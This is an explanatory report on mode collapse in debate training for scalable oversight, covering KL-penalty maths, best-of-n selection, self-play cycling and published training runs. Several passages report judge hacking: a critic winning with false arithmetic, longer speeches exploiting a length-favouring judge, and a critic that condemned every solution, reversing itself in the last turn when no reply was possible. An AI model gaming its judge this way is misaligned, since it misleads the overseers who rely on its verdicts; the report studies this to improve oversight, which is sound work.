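# Mode collapse in debating language models: why trained debaters repeat a few arguments and how variety can be kept

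## How models are trained to debate, and what counts as collapse

In debate training, copies of a language model take different roles in a debate over a question, and a judge reads the debate and picks a winner. Training then makes the model more likely to give speeches like the winning ones. The judge can be a person, but in most experiments it is another language model, usually a weaker one. Researchers study debate training mainly as a form of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisors cannot reliably do or check alone.

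Mode collapse can develop during such training. A mode is a peak in a probability distribution, and a model has collapsed when nearly all its output comes from a few peaks although others of similar quality exist. A collapsed debater uses the same few arguments, or the same few ways of presenting a case, in debate after debate. Collapse is hard to diagnose because a debater that has found the best argument ought to repeat it.

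### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a zero-sum game between two agents. Both agents see a question and each states an answer, though the two answers may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A judge reads everything and decides which agent wins. The judge might be instructed, for example, to favour whoever said the most useful true thing. Each agent tries to maximise its own probability of winning.

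The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. Where it holds, they hope that play will settle into an equilibrium, a state in which neither agent can gain by changing its strategy alone. They hope that both agents will then tell the truth as convincingly as they can while searching for counter-arguments the other has missed.

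Debating models train by self-play, in which copies or earlier versions of one model fill all the debating roles. Programs have learned chess and Go the same way, and Go also shows why a weak judge might be enough. A novice cannot tell whether a professional's move is good, but can count the score after another professional has done everything possible to exploit its weaknesses.

### One training step

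In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics problems. The model played both a proposer, which offered a solution, and a critic, which argued against it. The judge was a smaller Gemini model that stayed fixed during training.

A training step starts with a problem and a random choice of whether to train the proposer's turn or the critic's. If the critic's turn is chosen, the model writes one solution as proposer, which stays fixed, and then several independent critiques of it. Each critique follows private reasoning that neither the judge nor the opponent sees. The judge reads the problem, the solution and one critique at a time, and votes eight times on whether the proposer wins. The proposer's reward r is its share of the votes,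 and the critic's is 1 − r, so a six-to-two vote for the proposer gives the proposer 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Critiques over the word limit lose some reward. The reward does not depend on the correct answer to the problem. The update then changes the model's weights to make critiques with higher rewards more probable. Roughly half of each batch trains the proposer and half the critic, and both halves change the same weights.

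Because the judge's opinion decides who wins, a model can also learn judge hacking, which means winning by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right. To find out what the opponent contributes, experimenters usually also train a single-player baseline, called consultancy in some papers, in which a model must convince the judge without an opponent.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, used preference training in place of the usual reinforcement learning. At each of its turns the debater under training writes two speeches for the same side, and the debate branches. A speech's reward is the judge's final confidence in that side, averaged over the branches that follow from it. The difference between two rewards becomes a target preference:

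P = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(r₀ − r₁)))

With the value they chose for debate, γ = 7, hypothetical rewards of 0.75 and 0.55 give a target of about 0.80. Training moves the model's preference between the two speeches towards that target. This preference depends on how much each speech's probability has changed since training began, multiplied by a coefficient β. The coefficient sets the strength of the KL penalty for moving away from the starting distribution. At their setting of β = 0.5, and ignoring a small extra term in the loss, the model reaches the target when the odds of the better speech against the worse one have risen about sixteenfold. At β = 1, a fourfold rise would be enough. A modest difference in the judge's confidence can therefore lead to a large difference in what the model produces.

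### Two common formats

In the assigned-answer format, each debater receives an answer to defend. Arnesen and colleagues took multiple-choice questions about short stories and gave one debater the correct answer and the other the wrong answer that human annotators had found most tempting. Each debater writes an opening speech without seeing the other's, then a second speech after reading both openings. The judge cannot read the story and sees only what the debaters quote from it. Assigning answers guarantees that the judge hears arguments for two different answers, but it makes one debater argue for something false.

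In the proposer-critic format, the proposer gives a single answer and the critic assesses it. Kenton and colleagues sometimes add a third turn, in which the proposer replies to the critique. Their standard prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but the critic's reward of 1 − r gave it credit only when the proposer lost votes, and late in training it rarely conceded. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a more open version without training, in which the critic decides whether to agree or disagree and both debaters can win.

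Neither format exactly matches the 2018 game, in which the agents choose their own answers and no agent has to lie. The choice of format matters for variety because it determines what can converge. When answers are assigned, they cannot converge, even if the arguments do.

### Debate in order to agree

The word "debate" also refers to multi-agent debate, a technique with nearly the opposite aim. Several copies of a model answer a question separately, read one another's answers and revise their own. After a few rounds, a selection step picks one final answer. The process doesn't declare a winning debater or change the model's weights. Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* describes work from 2023 in which copies that converged on an answer this way were right more often.

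Convergence is desirable when a question has a single correct answer, but it can be a drawback on creative tasks. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate*, found that debate made the results of separate runs more similar on such tasks. They ran each method fifteen times per prompt and scored the results from 1, for identical outputs, to 15, for wholly distinct ones. On scientific ideas from the model Gemma-3-12B, the score fell from 2.69 for direct answers to 2.44 after debate, a small drop from an already low level. They attributed the loss to copies of the model that start from identical prompts and drift towards the group, and to majority views crowding out minority ones.

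These causes take effect when agents read each other's answers, and the effect ends with the session. Any narrowing from debate training results from the reward and stays in the model's weights. Results on the cooperative technique are therefore indirect evidence about trained debaters, and a remedy that works in one setting may do little in the other.

### Four levels at which output can narrow

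An invented debate shows how the levels differ. A village council is deciding whether to replace its old stone bridge with a steel one. Early in training, speeches in favour mention the weight of the fire engine or the price of repairs. Speeches against mention a year without a road to the school, or point out that the drawings put the new deck below the high-water mark of the last great flood.

Wording narrows when every speech against the bridge opens with "The plans speak for themselves" and follows the same four-sentence structure, even though some speeches still discuss the flood and others the school. The council finds this tedious but loses little, because it still hears different arguments.

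An argument type is a class of arguments that make the same point, however phrased. Suppose that every speech against the bridge is now about the school road, worded differently each time, and none mentions the flood any more. A count of distinct phrases would still indicate healthy variety, even though the debater has only one objection left.

A tactic is a way of presenting a case that a debater can use on any question. For example, it can put its claims in bold type whether the topic is floods or schools. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) gives another example, from a search that evolved the instructions given to debaters. Several prompts, sampled between the first and twentieth generations, tell the debater to begin by establishing itself as the leading authority on the topic. These prompts belong to one category of the search, so their similarity does not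 prove collapse.

The range of answers defended narrows when both debaters choose to argue for replacing the bridge and neither argues for keeping it. This can happen only when debaters choose their own positions. A similar failure occurs in a related kind of self-play, where a model learns from disagreement that it generates itself. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) identifies the characteristic failure there as trivial agreement, where one side concedes and the exchange shrinks to a single pass.

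Variety at one level doesn't guarantee variety at another. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared essays by people with essays by models that had no debate training. Asking the models for diverse essays brought their split between support and opposition close to that of the human essays, but they still left out many of the arguments people had made. Among essays with the same main argument, the models' supporting points were also more repetitive than the human writers'.

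### Collapse and justified convergence

Irving and colleagues expected good debaters to focus on a single line of argument. In their example, Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. Neither lists the beaches, the temperatures or the other merits of the two places. In optimal play, the debaters argue only the line that decides the question, and an agent that switches to another line has in effect admitted defeat. If the flood mark is the decisive objection to the steel bridge, a critic that raises it in every debate about that bridge is debating well.

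From here on, this report says a model has collapsed if it has stopped making arguments about as strong as the ones it still makes. An argument's strength is the rate at which it wins before a stated judge against a stated opponent. To test for collapse, an evaluator takes an argument type that the model produced early in training and no longer produces, puts it back into debates on the same question, and counts the wins. Suppose the school objection wins 60 debates in 100. If the flood objection, restored by hand, wins 58, the model has collapsed, because it dropped an argument about as good as the one it kept. If the flood objection wins only 20, the convergence was justified as far as that judge is concerned.

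Published results seldom include win rates for the arguments that became rare during training. Kenton and colleagues report, from a qualitative reading of transcripts, that their critic developed two main strategies, one of which was to point out steps that the proposer really had skipped. Without those win rates, the pattern fits collapse and justified convergence equally well.

The test also has the judge's blind spots, because a judge can rate a true argument as weak. A judge that knows nothing about rivers may dismiss the flood objection. The objection then scores badly and its disappearance counts as justified, even though the village is building its bridge below the waterline.

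### Why lost variety matters for oversight

For the simplest debate, with one statement from each side, Irving and colleagues write the ideal outcome as ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), which means that there is an answer x to the question q that the judge H accepts whatever the reply y. The judge hears only one reply, so the judge's confidence depends on the critic having searched the possible replies and picked the strongest. Once a critic no longer produces the flood objection, a bridge that survives criticism has been tested only against the objections the critic still produces.

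A weak judge is badly placed to supply what the debaters leave out. In the experiments of Arnesen and colleagues, the judge doesn't see a passage unless a debater quotes it. Elasky and colleagues let judges see the whole task, and debate beat the single-player baseline for three of five pairings of debater and judge. In those three, the rate at which judges endorsed wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, because the critic gave them something specific to check, such as an input that makes a program fail.

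Most of that help came early in the debate. Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals and saw no measurable change in the judges' performance, and Arnesen and colleagues found that judges were as accurate in one-turn debates as in two-turn debates. If this holds more widely, the range of points in the opening speeches matters more than skill in replying to them, and a loss of variety in those speeches would hurt judges the most.

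The damage can also stay hidden for a while. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both agents learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because there are none left to expose. The problem only becomes visible when one agent starts lying again and wins.

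## Why winning before a fixed judge narrows the arguments

Narrowing can happen even when the training algorithm works correctly. Suppose a critic wins 70 debates in 100 with the flood objection and 60 in 100 with the school objection. Training will then favor the flood objection. With a frozen judge, the gap between the two win rates doesn't have to shrink however often the critic repeats itself, so training can keep pushing it toward the same argument. The KL penalty might limit this, as might an opponent that learns to answer overused arguments, but both give less protection than one might expect.

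### The optimum under a KL penalty

Suppose a critic has three objections to the steel bridge: the closed school road, the flood mark and the loss of a historic monument. Before training it raises them in 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of its debates. Against a fixed opponent and judge they win at rates of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.65. Write π₀(a) for the starting share of objection a, π(a) for its share after training and r(a) for its win rate. Training with a KL penalty maximises

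J(π) = Σ π(a) r(a) − β Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π₀(a))

The first sum is the average win rate. The second is the KL divergence, which measures how far the shares have moved from where they started, and β sets the price of moving. The best shares are

π*(a) = π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes them add up to 1.

The proof is short. Taking logarithms of the second formula gives r(a) = β log π*(a) − β log π₀(a) + β log Z. Put this into J and the π₀ terms cancel, which leaves

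J(π) = β log Z − β Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π*(a))

The remaining sum is the KL divergence from π to π*. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal, so J is highest at π*. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives this identity for KL-penalised training in general. Such training amounts to fitting the model to a fixed target, whose shape determines how much variety the model can keep.

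| | School road | Flood mark | Monument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Starting share | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Target at β = 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Target at β = 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Target at β = 0.01 | under 0.001 | over 0.99 | 0.004 |

At β = 0.05 the penalty still preserves some variety. The starting mix wins 0.640 of its debates and incurs no penalty. A critic that raises only the flood wins 0.700 but incurs a penalty of 0.060, so its net score is also 0.640. The target mix does better, winning 0.676 with a penalty of 0.017, for a net score of 0.659. At β = 0.01 the penalty for moving away from the starting mix is a fifth as large, and the best policy is to raise the flood almost every time. The monument objection nearly disappears, although it wins only five fewer debates in a hundred than the flood.

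The ratio between any two arguments' shares changes by a factor of exp((r(a) − r(b))/β), so it changes exponentially with the difference in their win rates. Some training runs use a much smaller β than any in the table. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026), which studies reasoning rather than debate, lists a KL coefficient of 0.001. With that value, if one argument wins one more debate in a hundred than another, the ratio of its share to the other's is multiplied by about 22,000.

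Arnesen and colleagues used a gentler form of preference training to train actual debating models. If their model reached its preference targets exactly, their settings of γ = 7 and β = 0.5 would act like a β of about 0.07 in the formula above. The three objections would then have probabilities of roughly 0.24, 0.57 and 0.19.

Some runs adjust β during training. According to the RLHF Book's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, the first paper to train language models with human feedback chose a target divergence and let a controller raise or lower β to hold it. Such a target limits how far the model moves in total, but not in which direction. Moving entirely onto the flood objection produces a divergence of log(1/0.3), or about 1.2. The target covers everything about a speech, including its wording and length, and any target above 1.2 allows a complete collapse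 onto one argument.

The anchor can also move, as when training runs in rounds and each round's penalty refers to the model from the round before. Xu, Lu and colleagues give the solution for this case, in which each round multiplies the shares by exp(r/β) again. Ten rounds at β = 0.5 give the shares in the row for β = 0.05, and fifty rounds give those in the row for β = 0.01. A penalty that looks strict in each round therefore doesn't limit how far the model can move over many rounds.

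*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum for an adversarial game but concludes that KL and entropy terms prevent mode collapse, because every option that starts with a probability above zero stays above zero. This is true of the formula, but at β = 0.01 the school objection would appear in only about 0.00008 of debates, or one in 13,000, so a village council would practically never hear it.

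The table was also calculated as if all speeches of one type were equally strong, but real speeches vary. For example, suppose two types start with equal shares and β = 0.05. Every speech of the first type wins 0.70 of its debates. Half the speeches of the second type win 0.50 of their debates and half win 0.80, for an average of 0.65. The second type ends up with 3.7 times the share of the first, because the exponential gives so much weight to its best speeches. Training can therefore favour an argument type that is weaker on average if some versions of it suit the judge very well.

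### Equally strong arguments keep their starting shares

If all three objections won at 0.65, the factor exp(r/β) would be the same for each and cancel, leaving the target at the starting probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for every value of β. The penalty preserves the model's preferences from before debate training, so it cannot raise a neglected argument to the level of an equally good one. An objection used in one debate in a thousand would stay at that rate even if it won as often as the others. Starting models may already be narrow, partly because the people who rated their earlier outputs tended to prefer typical-sounding text.

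Without a penalty, the reward does not determine which of several equally scored arguments a model comes to favour. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines training in which an output either passes or fails, and finds that every mixture of passing outputs scores the same. A model that always gives the same correct answer therefore does as well as one that gives fifty different ones. Similar ties occur in debate when several arguments would each win all the judge's votes. If chance in sampling then shifts the model towards one of them, the reward does not correct this.

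### Whether the objective or the algorithm is at fault

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the usual settings, a weak penalty and equal rewards for correct answers, put most of this target's probability in one place. A training algorithm that works perfectly will then produce a narrow model. They add that an entropy bonus, a common remedy, has the same exponential sensitivity to reward. An entropy bonus is a KL penalty with equal starting shares. In the bridge example at β = 0.05, it would give 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24, which is hardly more varied than before.

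Other researchers attribute the loss of diversity to the way training fits the model to the target. The divergence in the derivation above is a "reverse" KL divergence, because it averages over the model's own outputs. It penalizes the model heavily for producing outputs that the target lacks, but only lightly for leaving out parts of the target. A "forward" divergence averages over the target's outputs instead, so it penalizes omissions heavily. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, argue that reasoning models lose diversity because reinforcement learning implicitly uses the reverse kind. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) takes the same view and proposes training that approximates the forward kind.

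The model still narrows if the forward divergence replaces only the penalty. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the optimum for a forward penalty and shows that all strategies other than the best together get a share of at most β(1 − s)/Δ, where s is the best strategy's starting share and Δ is its lead over the runner-up. For the three objections at β = 0.01, that bound is 0.14, and solving the equations gives shares of about 0.05, 0.91 and 0.04. This is an improvement, because the weaker arguments now shrink in proportion to β instead of exponentially, but the flood objection still appears in about nine debates in ten. *Beyond Mode Collapse* instead proposes changing how the model fits the target, but a forward fit helps only if the target itself is broad.

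In the three-argument case, GX-Chen and colleagues have the stronger case, because a model can represent any mix of three shares without leaving one out. Real speeches are harder to fit, and both causes may operate at once. Researchers could separate them by computing the target from the starting shares and measured win rates, then comparing it with the trained model. If the two match, the objective is responsible for the narrowing. If the model is narrower than its target, the algorithm has reduced variety further.

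The remedy that GX-Chen and colleagues propose follows from the ratio of shares. Two outputs have equal probability in the target when

r(a) − r(b) = β log(π₀(b)/π₀(a))

Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation raises the reward of good outputs that the starting model rarely produces until this condition holds. If all three objections won equally often, the monument objection would need a bonus of about 0.046 at β = 0.05 to become as likely as the school road objection. In the reported experiments, the method increased diversity without reducing quality in language models and in a model that designs molecules. The experiments did not include debaters, for whom someone would first have to decide which arguments count as good.

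### Best-of-n and the single best speech

Best-of-n means drawing n outputs and keeping the one the judge scores highest. It changes no weights, yet it narrows output in much the same way. Take a pool of N speeches ranked by the judge's score, with rank 1 the worst and rank N the best, and draw n of them with replacement. The probability of keeping the speech with rank k is

P(k) = (k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ

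The first term is the chance that no draw ranks above k, and the second is the chance that every draw ranks below it. The top speech's chance is therefore 1 − ((N − 1)/N)ⁿ, which approaches 1 as n grows. In a pool of 50, it rises from 0.02 with one draw to 0.18 with ten and 0.98 with two hundred.

Best-of-n selection depends only on the order of the scores. If the judge scores each of the three bridge objections at its win rate, best-of-4 selects the flood objection 76% of the time and best-of-10 selects it 97% of the time. These percentages would be the same if the flood objection led by only a thousandth of a point. Under a KL penalty with β = 0.05, a lead that small would hardly matter.

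Arcadia Alignment, a scalable oversight research group, used best-of-n sampling as a less compute-intensive stand-in for debate training. It drew 50 solutions per question from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 critiques of each solution, then used a weaker judge's scores to select among them. The questions covered programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. Adding a critic often made the selected solutions more accurate. Selecting the strongest critiques, instead of taking the critic's ordinary output, made no clear difference overall.

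A follow-up analysis separated two effects of drawing more critiques and found that averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques had a large effect, while shifting towards the most damaging ones had little effect in most settings. This evidence comes from debate without training, and averaging also removes noise from the scores, so it doesn't prove that a wide range of critiques helped. But the result suggests that a critic that pursues the strongest attack can lose variety and gain little.

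Selection by the judge's score rewards a critique that states a counterexample confidently, whether or not its numbers are correct. In one programming task from Arcadia Alignment's transcripts, a random walker starts at the centre of a tree with N arms of length M, and the program must compute the expected number of steps to visit every vertex. The proposer had guessed a formula. One critique tested it on two arms of length one, calculated 6 steps, which matched the formula, and left the proposer with a win rate of 0.59. Another critique asserted that the answer for the same case was 4, and the proposer's win rate fell to 0.0. The correct answer is 5, so the judge was right to reject the formula but relied on false arithmetic to do so.

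Best-of-n treats each question separately, as Arcadia Alignment points out, so it can't reveal a habit that spreads from one question to the next. In debate training, every question updates the same weights. Training reinforces the flood objection only in debates about bridges and rivers, but it can reinforce a tactic such as claiming a counterexample in every debate where that tactic helps. Tactics will therefore probably narrow sooner than argument types.

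### What an opponent can do about predictability

So far each argument's win rate has been fixed, as it is when a model faces only a judge or an unchanging opponent. In self-play the opponent also learns, so an argument's win rate depends on what the opponent has learned to expect.

In a hypothetical debate, two debaters write their opening speeches without seeing each other's, and each chooses one of three kinds: a calculation, a broad survey of points, or an attack on the other side's sources. The calculation beats the survey because the judge prefers depth. The survey beats the attack because it has too many sources to discredit. The attack beats the calculation by casting doubt on its inputs. Each kind wins 60% of its debates against the kind it beats, and two speeches of the same kind split their debates evenly.

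A debater who always opens with a calculation will soon face an opponent who always attacks sources, and will win only 40% of debates. The only mix that no opponent can exploit uses each of the three kinds of argument a third of the time. All three then win equally often, so a debater gains nothing by favouring one. Competition alone keeps the arguments varied, without a bonus for variety or a penalty for repetition.

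Suppose the judge favors numbers, which adds a bonus b to the calculation's win rate against each of the other two. At b = 0.05, the calculation beats the survey 0.65 of the time and loses to the attack on sources only 0.55 of the time. In equilibrium, all three kinds must still win half the time against the mix, so the shares of calculation, survey and attack on sources are in the proportion 0.10 : 0.10 − b : 0.10 + b.

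| Judge's bonus for calculations | Calculation | Survey | Attack on sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 0.05 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.63 |
| above 0.10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At first, calculations, the favoured kind, keep their one-third share, while the attack on sources, which beats them, becomes more common and the survey, which loses to them, becomes less common. Once the bonus passes 0.10, the calculation beats both alternatives and the equilibrium jumps to calculations alone. A small increase in a judge's bias can therefore remove all the variety at once, with little earlier change in the favoured argument's share.

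Kenton and colleagues saw something like a bonus above the threshold in real debate training. In early runs without a word limit, the critic's speeches grew much longer, the judge favoured length, and the critic soon won on almost every problem. Such a bias need not narrow the arguments. If every kind of speech can be long, both debaters in a symmetric game will write long speeches and the bonus will cancel. The debaters will have converged on one tactic, but the bias will not have narrowed the types of argument, which will compete as before.

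### Why repetition often goes unpunished

The circle protects variety only if every argument has a counter that wins before this judge, and if being predictable makes a debater more likely to lose. Debate training often doesn't meet these conditions. In the simplest proposer-critic debate, the critic speaks last, so the proposer can't answer the critique even if it is predictable. The proposer can only prepare for it by writing solutions that leave less to attack.

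The judge itself adds no pressure toward variety, because it evaluates each debate separately. A village council that heard the school objection at every meeting would grow impatient with it, but a frozen judge model treats the thousandth instance like the first. Under the scoring rule of Kenton and colleagues, eight identical critiques that each receive six of eight votes get the same total score as eight different critiques with the same votes.

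*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this arrangement with scoring a whole set together. In a simple version of its example, a model draws four actions, and action A earns one reward while action B earns another. If the rewards add up across the draws, four As score 4, and so does any mixture of As and Bs. If each reward counts only once, however many draws earn it, four As score 1, while an even mix of A and B scores 1.875 on average. Repetition lowers the score only under the second rule, and ordinary debate training uses the first.

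Another weakness of self-play is that the opponent is a copy of the same model. If the model has stopped attacking sources, its copy will not attack them either, and the calculation will go unanswered even if it would be easy to rebut.

### Cycling

An opponent that does punish predictability can make the debaters cycle through kinds of argument without ever settling on a stable mix. When calculations are common, attacks on sources win and become common. Surveys then beat the attacks, and calculations beat the surveys. Anyone inspecting the model at a single moment would find it collapsed, although it used all three kinds of argument over the whole run.

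This can go wrong with the update that Xu and colleagues describe, for example when we apply it to the unbiased circle with β = 0.02 and let the model play against its own current mix.

| Updates | Calculation | Survey | Attack on sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.991 |
| 4 | 0.000001 | 0.994 | 0.006 |
| 8 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.000000004 |

Each update moves the mix further from equal thirds. (With win rates measured from an even contest, the KL divergence of the current mix from equal thirds grows by log Z at every update, and Z exceeds 1 unless all three kinds are winning equally often.) After four updates, nearly every speech is a survey. A calculation would beat a survey 60% of the time, but the model produces only about one calculation in a million speeches. The table is computed exactly, so even a kind of speech that rare can become common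 again. A training run learns only from the speeches it samples, so it would probably never sample a calculation, and the cycle would end in a permanent collapse to surveys. A penalty tied to the original model can damp the swings, as can training against many earlier opponents instead of only the latest.

There is little evidence on cycling in debate training. Kenton and colleagues paired proposers and critics from points in a run about 5% of training apart. Proposers improved against a given critic until roughly 40% of the way through training, and critics improved until roughly 25%. After that, win rates were fairly stable, with no clear cycles. Because the paired players were so close together in training, the test could have missed a slow cycle. The arguments could also have changed without affecting the win rates.

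### Entropy in proposer-solver self-play

Another kind of self-play offers indirect evidence about what happens when both roles learn. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, studied the Absolute Zero Reasoner, in which one model both writes and solves coding tasks. They call the task-writing role the proposer, but it offers no answer and faces no critic. Running the code determines the right solution, so there is no judge to persuade.

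Chae and colleagues measured entropy as the model's average uncertainty about its next word or word fragment. Entropy fell during training in models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. In the smaller model, freezing the proposer role, so that only the solver's attempts changed the weights, kept entropy higher. They think the likely reason is that updates from two roles double the pressure on the shared weights. Their experiment cannot distinguish this from the simpler explanation that a model with fewer updates changes less in every respect.

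They also counted the problems that the trained and original models each solved at least once in k attempts. The trained models solved more when k was small and the originals solved more when k was large, as one would expect if training had concentrated the output on fewer approaches. The drop at large k was not statistically significant. Changing the proposer's reward to favour tasks that the solver gets right half the time had little effect on entropy and lowered accuracy by 2%.

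These results come from coding tasks, and the entropy of the next word is a poor measure of how varied the arguments are, because it can stay high when only the wording varies. Freezing one side may also do more harm in debate than it did in coding. Kenton and colleagues report that preliminary runs with a frozen critic did no better than the single-player baseline, and some did worse. They concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer.

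## What trained debaters have been seen to repeat

A KL penalty can only preserve variety that a model already has, so the model's habits before debate training matter. Essays by models without such training suggest there is little variety to preserve. The training runs show which tactics spread once a judge's verdict becomes the reward.

### Narrow before training begins

Kim and colleagues collected 1,039 short essays from 195 debates in Room for Debate, a New York Times series where the invited writers in each debate answered the same question. They added 448 longer essays from 61 forums in the Boston Review. Five models, from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Minimax families, then wrote 23,381 essays on the same questions. A Gemini model extracted each essay's main argument and supporting points and labelled which of them overlapped. On a sample of 100 pairs of main arguments, its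 labels for substantial overlap matched each of two human annotators' labels 93% of the time.

An argument is unique if no other argument in the same group substantially overlaps with it. Overlaps are more likely in a large group, so Kim and colleagues compare samples of equal size. If an argument has d matches in a group of G arguments, the chance that a random sample of m arguments containing it includes none of those matches is

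C(G − 1 − d, m − 1) / C(G − 1, m − 1)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The unique rate is the average of this chance over the group. With nine writers and samples of five, an argument that two writers share counts as half unique, because the other writer turns up in half of the samples.

When the models received only the question, 3.4% of their main arguments in the New York Times debates were unique, compared with 65.3% of the human writers'. In the Boston Review forums, the rates were 18.4% and 78.6%. In a debate about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models produced the argument that people should keep up basic hygiene but not pursue total sterility. Two of the nine human writers made that argument. Others wrote about religious purification or how cultures differ in what they consider clean.

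The 3.4% figure exaggerates how narrow any one model is. Each model wrote several essays per debate, but the comparison used only one representative argument from each model, so it measures how alike the five models are and leaves out the variation among each model's own essays. The newspaper had also invited its contributors, presumably to get different views.

A second condition is more relevant to debaters because a single model had to write a whole set of essays that differed as much as possible. Unique rates ranged from 45% for GPT to 82% for Gemini, which is above the human rate. Yet each model covered only 50% to 55% of the distinct main arguments that people had made. All five together covered 73.9%, including 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made and 67.8% of those that only one person had made. Between 40% and 52% of each model's arguments matched nothing in the human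 essays. Some of these may be good arguments, but the study did not assess quality.

Models still repeat supporting points when their position is fixed. In 16 debates where people and models shared a main argument, 41.0% of the human writers' supporting points were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'. Asking for diversity raised the models' rate to 22.9%. Giving a model the main argument, background and tone of one human writer after another produced an average of 18.4%. The models tended to appeal to unnamed research or abstract principles, while people more often gave specific examples, such as a particular hurricane or kind of bicycle lane. A debater with an assigned answer may therefore start with few reasons for it.

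Judges could make this worse. Kim and colleagues ran six automatic evaluators, including reward models trained on human preferences, on essays from 102 debates. All six tended to prefer essays whose main argument also appeared in other essays, in 59% to 75% of debates for human essays and 62% to 72% for model essays. All but one of these results were statistically significant. A common argument may be common because it is good. But if a debate judge has the same preference, familiar arguments start with a higher win rate, and training amplifies the difference exponentially.

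### Three training runs

Besides the experiments of Arnesen and Kenton, a third run trained the open-weight model Qwen3-30B-A3B. Kenton and colleagues discuss this run, called "the Qwen run" here, as concurrent work.

| | Arnesen and colleagues | Qwen run | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debating model | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Gemini 2.5 Flash class |
| Frozen judge | GPT-4-Turbo, fine-tuned on human verdicts | Llama 3.1 8B, or the untrained Qwen model | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
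| Questions | Short stories that the judge cannot read | Competition mathematics | Harder competition mathematics |
| Format | Assigned answers | Proposer and critic | Proposer and critic |

The researchers did not count argument types in any of these runs. They counted quotations, compared win rates and read transcripts, so their evidence is much more about tactics than about arguments.

### Fresh evidence and repeated evidence

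Arnesen and colleagues published their experiment in 2024, using models that are now old. They fine-tuned the Llama model on debates by people and by GPT-4, then trained the final debater on about 15,000 pairs of speeches. It won 82.5% of debates against the fine-tuned model it started from, and judges of its debates chose the correct answer 4 percentage points more often.

The trained debater's speeches contained 96% more quoted words than the starting model's. The debater had settled on quoting more, probably for a good reason, since the judge could see the story only through quotations. But the word count doesn't measure how varied the quotations were. A debater could double its quoting and still choose the same kind of passage to make the same kind of point.

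The single-player model, by contrast, quoted 70% fewer words by the end of training, although the results varied so much that the drop was barely significant. In its second speech, 98% of the quoted material was repeated from its first. This did not evidently make it less persuasive, since the judge accepted its position 36% of the time before training and about half the time afterwards.

The 98% figure measures repetition within a single case. A model that quotes the same passage twice may still quote different passages and make different arguments when given a new story. The single-player model also had no opposing speech to answer, so it had less reason to look for new material in its second turn.

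Arnesen and colleagues also tested the speeches on a second judge, GPT-4o, which they did not fine-tune. Across successive versions of the debater, win rates with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, so versions that did better with the training judge also did better with GPT-4o. For the single-player model, the correlation was 0.51. The researchers suggest the debater had learned more generally useful ways of arguing, while the single-player model had learned what happened to work on its own judge.

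That interpretation is plausible, but a correlation doesn't reflect how high the win rates are. If every version of the debater had won ten fewer debates in a hundred with GPT-4o as the judge, the correlation would still have been 0.98. Both judges also came from OpenAI and may share weaknesses that a debater can exploit.

Another comparison helps separate the effect of hearing two sides from the effect of training with an opponent. Judges who read one single-player case were right 68% of the time. When they read two such cases, one for each answer, they were right 75% of the time, close to the 77% for real debates. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore came from reading both cases. The remaining two percentage points may reflect better habits the debaters learned from facing an opponent, as Arnesen and colleagues suggest for their fully trained models.

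### A critic that condemned every solution

In the Qwen run, a proposer solved problems from the harder levels of MATH, a standard collection of competition questions, and a critic responded. In a longer version, the proposer replied and the critic spoke last. The researchers compared both versions with a single-player baseline and with a model they rewarded directly for correct answers.

The critic learned to attack every solution harshly, correct or not. It repeatedly called the work inadequate, in emotive language. In the longer version, it often approved the solution at first and rejected it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. With the weaker judge, verdicts matched the truth much less often after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. A stronger judge slowed this but did not prevent it.

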